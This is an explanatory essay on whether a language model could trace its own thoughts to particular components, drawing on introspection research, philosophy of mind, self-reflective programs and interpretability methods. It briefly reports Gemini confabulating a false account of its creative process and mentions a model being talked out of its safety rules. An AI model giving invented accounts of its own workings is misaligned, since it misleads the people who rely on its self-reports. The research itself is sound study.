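# Can a self-reflecting AI tell which of its own parts produce its thoughts?

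## What would it mean to trace a thought to the part that produced it?

An AI system introspects when it forms accurate reports about its own internal states through a process inside the system. Interest in AI introspection has grown with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, because they talk about themselves so fluently. A model will give reasons for an answer when asked. Whether it could also identify which of its parts (such as a bit, artificial neuron, or subroutine) produced a given thought is a separate and much harder question. A "thought" here is an internal state that carries some content and affects what the system does next. The term implies nothing about consciousness.

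### What the parts are

Programmers divide ordinary software into named subroutines, blocks of instructions that each take certain inputs, do one job and return a result. When one subroutine calls another, the computer stores the place to return to afterwards. If the program crashes, it can print these stored places as a stack trace, which lists every subroutine active at that moment, often with line numbers. Many programs can also request their own stack trace while they run, so identifying the active part is routine. It is harder to find the cause of a failure, because the trace shows where the failure surfaced, and the mistake behind it may be in a subroutine that finished long before.

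A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Engineers don't write subroutines for the network's thoughts. They write a training procedure, which adjusts the weights until the network performs well. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, the researcher Chris Olah contrasted this with normal engineering, where people write source code and then compile it. With a neural network, the training objective turns directly into weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". The software that runs the network does contain subroutines, but they multiply grids of numbers in the same way whatever the network is working on, so a stack trace would look the same whether the network was writing a poem or preparing a tax return.

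Anyone who wants to name the responsible part must therefore first choose a level of description. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, shows the sizes involved. The counts of weights, layers and heads below come from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), and the bit count assumes the common format of 16 bits per weight.

| Level | What it is | In Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
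| Hardware bits | On/off values in memory chips | About 128 billion for the weights alone |
| Weights | Numbers that training fixes | 8.03 billion |
| Activations | Numbers that the network computes for one particular input | 4,096 per token in the stream between layers |
| Attention heads | Small units that copy information between tokens | 32 per layer, 1,024 in all |
| Layers | Successive stages of processing | 32 |
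| Features | Directions in the activations that stand for concepts | No settled count |
| Sentences | The text that comes out | As many as the user asks for |

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to that program's memory while it runs. Each weight describes how earlier activations affect later ones, so a weight on its own means very little. People describe thoughts as concepts and sentences, which are in the last two rows of the table. A component is a low-level part that does some of the computing, so it belongs further up. Components need not match concepts or sentences, and one neuron often takes part in several unrelated features.

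### How a transformer produces a word

Today's main language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that makes their parts easy to see. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B), which passes through the layers in order. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so at any depth the list is the sum of its starting values and everything the layers have added so far. This running total, one per token, is called the residual stream.

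A layer works in two steps. First, its attention heads copy information from the lists of earlier tokens into the list of the current one, which is how "it" at the end of a sentence can pick up the noun it refers to. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own contribution. Then a set of artificial neurons, units that each combine many inputs into one number, processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software usually picks the next token at random, favoring those with higher scores, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors them. It then adds the new token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

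Earlier processing can affect later processing through the text itself, which anybody can read, and through the stored activations at earlier tokens, which attention heads at later tokens can draw on. The model has no similar access to its weights. They act on the activations at every step, but no step copies a weight into the activations. Somebody could paste a table of weights into the prompt, but the model would process it like any other text.

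### That, what, where and which

Suppose a language model reads a cheerful ten-sentence letter about a winter holiday. The fourth sentence says that in late March, children were skating on a lake. An internal state representing danger becomes active at the word "lake", because one attention head, say head 11 in layer 20, has moved information there from "late March". (The example is invented, and real networks are rarely this simple.) Someone then asks the model what is happening inside it.

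The AI could report *that* it had an unusual reaction during the reading. It could report *what* the reaction was, such as a sense of danger. It could report *where* in its processing the reaction occurred, such as at the fourth sentence or a little past the middle layers. Researchers call this localization. Or it could report *which* component caused the reaction, such as head 11 in layer 20.

A model can get one of these right and still get the next wrong. It might detect a disturbance only because its activations are larger than usual, and their size doesn't indicate the content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found large open models that noticed a concept planted in their activations but named the wrong one, most often "apple". A model that correctly names danger may be unable to identify the sentence it came from, because by the end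 of the letter the attention heads may have copied the danger signal forward without its source. Correctly picking the fourth sentence doesn't identify the component either, because all 1,024 heads operate on that sentence. The four don't always come in order, since a model can get the place right without identifying the content. This is why Ferrara, who asks models separate questions about whether a change occurred, where it occurred and what kind it was, scores each answer separately.

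### When a report counts as introspection

A correct report can still come from the wrong source. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state, and each excludes a different kind of description that only appears introspective.

The first requirement is accuracy, which a model fails if it claims to know a fact it does not know. The second is grounding, which requires the description to depend causally on the model's internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" is accurate but fails the grounding requirement, because it learned the phrase in training and would repeat it whatever was happening inside. A model that had memorised "head 11 in layer 20" from a research paper would fail in the same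 way.

The third criterion, internality, requires that the causal path from state to description stay inside the model. Lindsey gives an example that fails this criterion, in which a model notices odd things it wrote earlier and infers that a user has talked it out of its safety rules. The inference is useful, but it relies on the transcript, so any reader of the transcript could make it too.

Lindsey's last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires that a model internally represent its state *as* a thought about something before or during its report. Suppose experimenters stimulate neurons that push a model toward the word "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The question leads the model to begin "I am thinking about", and the push supplies "love". The report is true, and the state caused it by an internal route, but the model had not represented the state as a thought about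 love before the word came out. Lindsey concedes that the experiments offer only indirect evidence of such a representation.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that accurate reports could settle this last point. They imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. Its reports would be reliable and directly caused by the activations, but it would not be monitoring internal states as such. They contrast this with reflective programs, which can obtain descriptions of the values in their own memory and act on those descriptions, whereas an ordinary program only uses the values. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, are more lenient. They accept the detection of an internal change as introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and more than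 a direct translation of the change into words. This disagreement matters less for the question of components, because a rule that checks only the size of activations could report that something happened but not which component was responsible.

A confabulation is a sincere-sounding account that a model gives of its own thinking without having looked at it. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan attribute this to mimicry, since the training text contains many human accounts of writing poems. A confabulation can also happen to be true. The model with the holiday letter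 might guess, as any reader would, that the ice worried it, and its answer could match a real report word for word. Conversation alone can't distinguish a confabulation from a real report, so experimenters such as Lindsey set the internal state themselves and then ask the model about it.

A real report would draw on what philosophers have long called privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can recognise in themselves without watching their own behaviour, while everybody else has to look for signs. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to machines by counting a process as introspection only if it yields information about internal states more reliably than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less.

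Song and colleagues were responding to a looser definition from Comșa and Shanahan, who had accepted a minimal case in which a model writes a sentence, judges how wild it is, and infers whether its temperature setting is high or low. Song and colleagues liken this to a patient who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer. When they tested four models, the self-reports mostly followed the instruction to write a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was, and the models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were.

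The stricter definition is more useful for tracing thoughts to components, because outsiders can do such tracing too and a self-report is only worth having if it adds something. But Song and colleagues remark in a footnote that an efficient shortcut to the value of a single neuron would intuitively not count as introspection, plausibly because such a state is too "low level", and that the definition could easily exclude it. If it did, a model might trace its thoughts perfectly and still not count as introspecting, even though its ability would be just as real.

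### How an outsider does it

Researchers who have a model's weights and activations in front of them can trace states to components, at least in part, and their methods set the standard for any self-report. They often begin with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a fact off the activations. For a yes-or-no fact such as "danger is present", the probe multiplies each of the *n* numbers in a token's list by a coefficient and adds up the results:

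score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Here the *h*'s are activations. The researcher fits the *w*'s and *b* on labelled examples, without changing the language model. A score above zero means yes. The researcher then checks the probe on examples that were not used to fit it.

A probe can recover information that a model's answers do not reflect. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a 64-layer model nine short sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. They also fitted a probe on 288 labelled trials to identify the sentence from the 5,120 activations at the last token. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

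Probing the holiday-letter model at every token and layer would show where information about danger first becomes readable. It can't show which part produced that information, because many heads and neurons add to the same list, and a probe may also pick up information that the model never uses.

To find causes, researchers use activation patching. They run the model twice under different conditions, replace one component's output in one run with its output from the other, and see what changes. Zou and colleagues planted a concept at one of ten token positions and had the model name the position. They then swapped in each head's output from an undisturbed run, one head at a time, and measured the drop in correct answers. For most heads the drop was close to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the 1,024 heads stood out, head 24 in layer 17. A small drop is weaker evidence than a large one because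 other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a disabled component, as Ferrara also notes.

In the letter example, a researcher would write a second version that says "late January", run the model on it, and record every head's output. The researcher would then patch those outputs into the original run one at a time until the danger state disappeared, which takes up to 1,024 extra runs for a single thought. To match this result by introspection, the model would have to name head 11 in layer 20 without having read the researcher's notes. It would also have to name a different head when a different head had produced the state.

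## Why might a self-reflecting machine be unable to find its own parts?

Decades before transformers existed, Hilary Putnam, Marvin Minsky and Douglas Hofstadter each described a machine that reports on its own thinking but cannot observe its own circuits. All three were mainly interested in people, and they used machines to argue that some old puzzles about the mind would arise for any system that describes itself, whatever it is made of. What their arguments imply about components depends on how the machine is built, and programmers have built some machines differently from the ones these three described.

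### Putnam's robots

Hilary Putnam (1960), in *Minds and Machines*, began with Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical description of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a machine table lists what it does in each. Hensel (2008), in *From Weak to Strong Functionalism, and Back*, borrows an example from the logician Stephen Kleene with a single working state, S1. If the machine reads a 1, it leaves the 1 alone, moves one square right and stays in S1. If it reads a 0, it prints a 1 and stops. It therefore adds a 1 to the end of any row of 1s it starts on.

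Being in S1 means only following those instructions. An engineer could build the machine from vacuum tubes or cogs, and a clerk with a pencil could follow the table too. Putnam called states like S1 logical states, as opposed to physical states such as having a burnt-out tube.

Suppose the table tells a machine to print "I am in state A" whenever it is in state A. Mandik (2011), in *Dennett's 1969 account of introspective infallibility*, quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of this example, which Dennett took from Putnam. The state produces the printout directly, without the machine checking first. Putnam argued that a machine can't need to confirm every state before entering it, because confirming would take further states, each of which would need confirming too, and the machine would never get started. So the question of how the machine knows it is in state A has no informative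 answer. Putnam thought that "How do I know I have a pain?" sounds odd for the same reason.

He contrasted this with a machine that reports "Vacuum tube 312 has failed". It makes sense to ask how the machine found that out, and the answer is a series of steps. Perhaps a sensor measured the current through the tube and a routine compared the reading with the normal value.

Putnam then imagined a community of robots. In Hensel's retelling, they have sense organs, can move about, and can report some of their internal states. They know about as much science as people did in the late 1950s, but don't fully know their own internal structure. After some research, they find correlations such as "Whenever I am in state A, flip-flop 105 is on". (A flip-flop is a small circuit that stores one bit.) For a robot, "I am in state A" is an observation, while the sentence about the flip-flop is part of a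 theory. Robot philosophers could therefore argue about whether being in state A is the same thing as having flip-flop 105 on, and they would soon reproduce most of the human debate about mind and body.

Putnam (1964) retold the story in *Robots* with a robot that can correctly say that something looks red whenever its flip-flop 72 is on. The robot can say this even if it has no idea that the flip-flop is on or what a flip-flop is. It can't give reasons for "it looks red", but it needs reasons for "flip-flop 72 is on", which come from a theory that the robots have tested and from its present observations. Putnam wrote that until the robots developed that theory, they would know no more about their insides than an ancient Greek knew about the nervous system.

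Putnam listed the conditions under which all this must happen. The system uses language, builds theories, has senses and can do experiments. At the start it does not know its own physical make-up "except superficially", and it learns more by investigation. Putnam therefore assumed that the robots begin ignorant of their flip-flops. He did not try to show that every robot must begin that way, and he didn't need to for his purposes. His example of tube 312 shows how a designer could make an exception. If a sensor on flip-flop 72 were connected to the robot's speech system, the robot could announce the flip-flop's state as readily as it announces a colour.

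### Rorty's criticism

Richard Rorty attacked the half of Putnam's picture in which the machine knows its logical states automatically. In *Functionalism, Machines, and Incorrigibility* (1972), he argued that nothing like Putnam's account of a machine's "privacy" would work. Leach and Tartaglia, who edited Rorty's early papers in *Mind, Language, and Metaphilosophy*, summarize his complaint as being that logical states are too easy to come by. Anything is in as many of them as there are programs that someone is willing to write. Kleene's machine is adding one to a number, but it is also searching for the end of a row, and someone could write a table that treats it as a timer. According to Rorty, people settle on one description of a computer because its designers made it act in characteristically human ways. The resemblance between its states and a mind's comes from that choice.

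Rorty had a different explanation of why nobody corrects another person's report of pain. Tortoreto (2024), in *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility*, gives Rorty's definition of an incorrigible belief as one for which no accepted procedure could make it rational to believe the opposite. The person could still be wrong, but speakers have a practice of not correcting such reports, and that practice could change. By this standard the machine's "I am in state A" looks rather weak, because an engineer with the machine table and a meter has a procedure that could show that the report is wrong.

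A defender of Putnam can reply that most of Rorty's extra programs aren't legitimate. A description made up afterwards fits only what the machine happened to do, whereas the program it is actually running also determines what it would have done with a different tape. This rules out many rivals, but several legitimate descriptions at different levels of detail will usually remain.

Rorty's objection doesn't make it easier or harder for a robot to learn about its circuits, since flip-flop 105 is on or off however anyone describes the machine. The objection matters for identifying the state to be matched with a part, because anyone who asks which part produced state A must first say which description of the machine contains "state A".

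### Minsky's self-models and Hofstadter's self-symbol

Putnam assumed that his robots were ignorant of their parts, and Minsky offered a reason why they would be. *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) starts from the observation that to answer a question about something without examining it, a system must consult something inside itself, which Minsky called a model. A man who says how tall he is consults his model of himself, which Minsky wrote as M\*. To say what *kind* of thing he is, he must describe that model in general terms, which requires a model of the model, M\*\*.

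Minsky thought that people's self-models have two loosely joined halves, one dealing with the body as a physical object and the other with goals, meanings and social life. When someone tries to describe himself in general terms, he finds these two halves and says that he has a body and a mind. He gets confused when he tries to explain how they connect, because the boundary between the halves is indistinct in his model. Minsky expected intelligent machines to be just as confused, and as stubborn in their convictions about mind and body. An observer could learn only about the machines' self-models from those convictions.

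The self-model leaves out the low-level parts because they are of little use there. Minsky argued that the basic concepts of neurophysiology are too remote from everyday mental events to explain them conveniently, much as chemists still need chemistry although quantum theory underlies it. An advanced problem-solver needs to represent its own goals and resources so that it can plan, but a list of its flip-flops wouldn't help with that. This gives a designer a good reason to leave the circuits out, though a designer who cared about repairs would have an equally good reason to include them.

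Minsky also rejected the idea that a complete self-model is logically impossible because it would have to contain a model of itself, which would contain another, and so on. A Turing machine can print out an entire description of itself, still have room for other computing, and even use the description to calculate what it would do in a hypothetical situation. He ruled out a machine that analyses every step as it takes it, but he saw no logical limit to a machine with enough memory examining a recorded earlier state in full detail.

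In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter imagined a robot that has to choose between left and right. The robot contains symbols, which are active patterns that stand for things in the world. One of them, the self-symbol, stands for the robot itself. The symbols interact to produce a decision, but the self-symbol can't monitor all the robot's internal processes, so the robot can't tell where the decision came from. It still has some ideas about the decision's origin, whereas an ordinary chess program has none about the origin of its moves. Hofstadter proposed that the feeling of free will comes from this balance between self-knowledge and self-ignorance.

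The argument has a gap, at least if "where it came from" means a component, because a robot that can't monitor everything in itself may still be able to monitor which component made a decision. A stack trace leaves out nearly everything a program does but still shows which subroutine was running. Hofstadter's robot would only need each decision to be labeled with the process that made it. He also didn't regard the robot's ignorance as a consequence of Gödel's theorem, the proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He saw nothing in the theorem to prevent us from understanding how brains work in general, and he treated understanding one's own brain in full detail as a very different project.

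### The argument in steps

Putnam, Minsky and Hofstadter had different aims, but on the question of components their arguments come down to something like this:

1. When a machine answers a question about itself, it can use only the information that reaches the part of it that answers.
2. That information describes the machine's states by what they mean or do, and leaves out which components produce them.
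3. Nobody can work out the components from such a description alone.
4. So the machine cannot say which component produced a thought, unless it investigates itself as an outside scientist would.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1, that only information reaching the answering part can help, is hard to deny, apart from lucky guesses. Its clearest form is in Dennett's *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, which describes a program made of subroutines, one of which does the printing. The printing routine can publish only what other routines pass to it, however much information they exchange among themselves. Dennett compares this to the White House under President Ford, where the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, worked with information that never reached the press secretary, Ron Nessen, so the public could not get it from Nessen. Information can also be lost between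 routines inside a program. In an example Dennett takes from Minsky, one routine in a chess program searches through many lines of play and then passes the executive routine a single number, which rates the position but includes none of the reasons for the rating.

Programmers can follow a program's progress by adding a "trace", which prints its intermediate steps. Dennett stresses that this takes extra work, because someone has to connect the printing routine to those steps. The principle in premise 1 therefore explains both why a machine without such a connection lacks access to its own steps and how it could gain access if someone added one.

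The claim that a description of meanings won't reveal the components (premise 3) also holds up. As Putnam pointed out in 1964, robots with different physical constitutions could share the same psychology and mean the same thing by "I have the sensation of red". A listener couldn't tell from the sentence what the speaker was made of, and neither could the speaker. But the claim applies only while the description is free of information about parts, and a signal can easily carry such information. McDermott, in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, remarks that when a signal arrives from a toe, its content includes where the pain is as well as the fact that there is pain. A designer could attach a sender's address to any internal signal in the same way. (The toe's signal gives the address of the toe, of course, and not that of the neurons which handle it.)

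The remaining premise, premise 2, is that the machine's information about itself omits the components. Logic doesn't require this omission, because a program can have a complete description of itself, and programs commonly find out which of their own routines is active.

### A program that has its own code

A program that prints its own text seems impossible at first. The print command would have to contain the whole text, including the print command, which contains the whole text, and so on without end. The way out is to use one piece of text twice, as instructions and as data. This line of Python, a common programming language, does it:

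```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first half stores a template as `s`, and `s % s` then fills in that template with itself. Python replaces `%r` with a quoted copy of the template and turns `%%` into a single `%`. The result is the line above, character for character.

Once a program can rebuild its own text, it can do other things with it besides printing. The next one measures it:

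```
s = 's = %r; code = s %% s; print(len(code))'; code = s % s; print(len(code))
```

It prints 77, which is the number of characters in that line.

Kleene had proved in 1938 that this always works. Give every program a number, and write φₑ(*y*) for what program *e* does with input *y*. Kleene's recursion theorem implies that for any computable procedure *g* that takes a program and an input, there is some program *e* for which

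φₑ(*y*) = *g*(*e*, *y*) for every input *y*.

The program *e* does to itself what *g* does to any program. If *g* lists the subroutines that a program would use on input *y*, then *e* lists the ones it would use on *y*.

The proof uses the same trick as the Python line. Let *d*(*x*) be the program that takes an input *y* and runs program *x* on the pair (*x*, *y*), so that *x* receives its own number as data. The procedure that computes *g*(*d*(*x*), *y*) from *x* and *y* is computable, so some program *n* carries it out. Now choose *e* = *d*(*n*). Then

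φₑ(*y*) = φₙ(*n*, *y*) = *g*(*d*(*n*), *y*) = *g*(*e*, *y*).

In the Python example the template corresponds to *n*, and filling the template with itself corresponds to *d*.

The theorem shows that complete self-description is not contradictory. It is less helpful as a model of introspection, because the program rebuilds its text from a stored template instead of reading the code it is running. If a hardware fault changed an instruction in memory during the run and the program still finished, it could print the original text. That printout would describe the program as designed, not the altered version in memory, so by Lindsey's criteria it would not be grounded in the program's current state. The text also doesn't show which part of the program is working at a given moment.

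### Programs that inspect themselves while running

In his 1982 doctoral thesis at MIT, Brian Cantwell Smith described 3-Lisp, a language he designed to let a program examine its own running. Lisp programs commonly run through another program, the interpreter, which reads each expression and carries it out. Normally a program cannot access its interpreter. In 3-Lisp, a programmer can write "reflective" procedures that run as if they were part of the interpreter. When the program calls one, the procedure receives the expression the interpreter is working on, a table of the current values of all the variables, and a representation of what the interpreter will do next with the result. The procedure can read and change these, and the changes take effect when the program resumes.

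A 3-Lisp program can stop halfway through a calculation and find out which procedure is waiting for the answer. It can do the same to its interpreter, which is itself a 3-Lisp program running on another interpreter, and so on up an endless tower. The computer creates a level only when a program uses it. But every level is more Lisp, so the program cannot inspect the hardware or the code that makes 3-Lisp run on a particular computer. Hofstadter had made a related observation about Lisp programs that rewrite themselves. At the interpreter's level, only the interpreter is running, and the program's changes to itself are changes to data.

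More ordinary languages have tools that need no tower. In Python, a routine can ask for the name of whichever routine called it:

```
import inspect

def report():
    return inspect.currentframe().f_back.f_code.co_name

def check_for_danger():
    return report()

print(check_for_danger())
```

This prints `check_for_danger`. If another routine calls `report`, the program prints that routine's name instead. The answer is accurate and depends on which routine actually made the call, and the information never leaves the program. The model with the holiday letter would have to do something comparable with its attention heads. These few lines of Python have a connection between the calling routine and the report that the language model lacks, even though they are no wiser than the model and don't understand danger.

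### Predictions that machines would know themselves better

Some writers expected such tools to let AI see its own workings better than people see theirs. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in *Making Robots Conscious of Their Mental States* (1995) that a robot would need considerable self-knowledge to function in the everyday world. He wanted robots to keep a journal of physical and intellectual events so that they could refer back to what they had believed and done. He noted that some introspective abilities that humans lack had already proved feasible and useful in limited settings.

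In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested giving an AI a sense for code, comparable to sight, which it could use to examine its own program. People have brain areas for vision but none for source code, so programmers have to work out slowly what a piece of code does.

These predictions seem to contradict Minsky, who expected machines to be as muddled as people, but the disagreement is mostly about what designers would choose to build. McCarthy had in mind robots that store their beliefs in memory as sentences in a logical language. Each belief is a readable item with an address, so finding the part that holds it is no harder than looking up a record. Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI whose code somebody had written and organised. Both could well be right about those kinds of machines, but nobody wrote or organised the inner workings of today's language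 models.

### Why access would not be enough

Minsky's *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984, later revised considerably) gives a further reason for doubt, which applies even to a machine with perfect access. An icon on a computer screen shows a user what a program is for but not how it works. Minsky thought that the conscious parts of a mind deal with the other parts in much the same way, through simple signs. A clear view of the trillions of connections underneath would not help, because scientists had looked at those connections through microscopes for years and still had no comprehensive theory of what they did.

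He also argued that the parts of a mind do different jobs and use different internal codes, and that the smaller the parts, the less their codes have in common. If one part sent another a query about how it worked, the second might be unable to translate the query, or the first might be unable to translate the reply.

This argument is against a machine *understanding* its parts, but the machine might still be able to *name* them. To report that tube 312 has failed, a machine needs only the tube's number and a sensor, not a theory of electronics. Names are useful in ordinary software because programmers choose them to describe what the code does, so a reader can roughly guess what a routine called `check_for_danger` is for. But a reader learns almost nothing from "head 11 in layer 20" until somebody has studied that head. A language model could in principle give the right number without knowing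 any better than its user what the head does.

By default, a trained network has no current rule to report. Minsky compared two ways of playing a piece of music. A beginner looks up the rule for each note, and so can examine every step before taking it. A practised player has assembled special mechanisms for the job and no longer consults the rules. Minsky likened the beginner to a program running under an interpreter, the arrangement 3-Lisp exploits, and the practised player to a compiled program. A trained network resembles the practised player, because no step in its processing consults a readable rule.

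Unlike the weights, the outputs of the attention heads do reach the residual stream, but they are added together there with no label showing which head each came from. Similarly, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 7 can't tell whether they were 3 and 4 or 5 and 2. Identifying a head may be somewhat easier than this, because each head adds a long list of numbers, and a later layer might learn to recognise one head's typical pattern. But the model would still have to connect that pattern with the words "head 11 in layer 20", and this connection is hardly any use for predicting ordinary text. Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program with access to its own code exists for any given task, but it provides no reason to think that training will find one.

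## Does a thought in a neural network have a particular component behind it?

The holiday-letter example assumed that a single attention head produced the danger state. If no single head did, a model that can't identify one hasn't missed anything. In real networks, concepts often share components, and sometimes no component is indispensable, so even a researcher with full access to the model may not find one component responsible for a thought.

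### Three features in two neurons

According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), some neurons represent a single concept. One might be active only when the model is representing danger, for example. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, though, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The paper's explanation is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so each feature is represented by a direction, meaning a pattern of activations across several neurons, and these patterns overlap. The paper calls this superposition.

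Suppose a network has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and has to represent danger, music and money. It could use these patterns:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 1 | 0 |
| Music | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Money | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph with one neuron on each axis, the patterns are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. Neuron 1 is involved in all three features, and neuron 2 is also involved in music and money. If neuron 1 has a value of −0.5, the feature could be music or money. A value of 0.87 on neuron 2 then shows that it is music.

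A later layer can work this out by multiplying the two activations by each feature's pattern and adding up the results:

- danger: (−0.5 × 1) + (0.87 × 0) = −0.5
- music: (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87) ≈ 1
- money: (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × −0.87) ≈ −0.5

The two scores of −0.5 are interference caused by the overlap between the patterns. Many artificial neurons turn negative numbers into zero, which here leaves only music, at its full strength.

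This works less well when features occur together. Danger and music add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the same sums then give each of them only half its strength. All three features together add up to (0, 0), so the neurons have the same values as when no feature is present. Superposition therefore suits features that are usually absent. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, a network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, and at 90% it stored all five. Larger networks have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

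The tiny networks prove that superposition can happen. In large language models it is still a hypothesis, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Neurons that respond to several things are only weak evidence for it, because they also appear in networks with spare capacity, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Whatever causes the overlap, someone tracing a thought can't identify the concept just from seeing that a shared neuron was active, or narrow a known concept down to one neuron.

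### Building better units

If neurons are poor units, researchers can try to find the directions instead. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a separate, smaller network that they train on a language model's activations. It describes each list of activations as a sum:

activations = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ + constant + error

The *d*'s are directions the autoencoder has learned, and each *f* measures how strongly its direction is present. There are many more directions than neurons, but training pushes most of the *f*'s to zero for any one input while keeping the error small. For the two neurons above, a successful autoencoder would find three directions. Researchers then look at the texts in which each feature is active and give it a name, such as "danger".

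A transcoder is a related network that takes the input to a layer's neurons and predicts their output, using sparse features in between. Researchers can replace the neurons with transcoders and calculate, for a single prompt, how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They draw the result as an attribution graph, with features as points and contributions as arrows.

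These tools have given researchers readable accounts of some answers, but those accounts are incomplete. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list several faults. The error in the sum above can influence the model's answer, and nobody knows what it represents. Training may split one concept across several features. It may also let a specific feature absorb cases from a general one. For example, a "winter sports" feature may stay off for skating because a "skating" feature covers it. Zou and colleagues add that a transcoder is a separately trained approximation, so its features may not reflect exactly how the model reached the answer. Several heads and many neurons may also have contributed to a single feature.

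### When a few neurons matter a great deal

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on plain neurons too early. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentence openings such as "The parents", which call for "are" instead of "is", and ranked the neurons by their estimated contribution to the choice. They kept the top neurons working normally and set all the others to their average activations. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of its preference for the right verb. When they instead set only those 200 to their averages, the preference almost vanished. Circuits built from autoencoder features were no more compact.

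The researchers also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They traced 257 neurons with high contributions and picked out 23 whose descriptions made sense. These fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

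Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found even more concentrated effects when they asked four models whether statements were true. They paired true statements with false ones that differed in one fact, then gave one or two neurons the activations they had on the other statement in the pair. This removed 53% to 57% of the models' overall preference for the right verdict. In Llama-3-8B, changing one neuron was enough.

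So responsibility isn't always spread thinly over thousands of components, even if most neurons have several functions. But a neuron can matter a great deal without carrying the thought in question. Yavuz (2026) tested a small Qwen model on questions about capital cities with two possible answers in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. By the usual standard, this makes the selected neurons look responsible for the answer. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed the preference, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons to answer well, but there was no sign that they held information about any particular capital.

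### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a set of components that together explain a behaviour. Researchers commonly test a proposed circuit by disabling the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour persists. More than one circuit can pass this test for the same behaviour.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough to check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits that did this perfectly and, on average, about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Slightly larger networks had many more explanations, but networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Large models, which do many things, may therefore have fewer competing explanations than their size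 suggests.

The problem appears in a real language model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using a standard test. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They defined a circuit as a set of connections that each carry one component's output to another. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both got every example right. The two shared only 96 connections.

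They also found a circuit of just three connections that got 86.7% of examples right on its own. When they cut any one of these connections in the full model, it still got at least 99.8% right, but when they cut any two, accuracy fell to about 31%. Somebody who tested the connections one at a time would therefore conclude that none of them mattered. The three connections lie end to end, so a single cut already breaks the path. Since a second cut does much more damage, the connections probably have other roles in the full model too.

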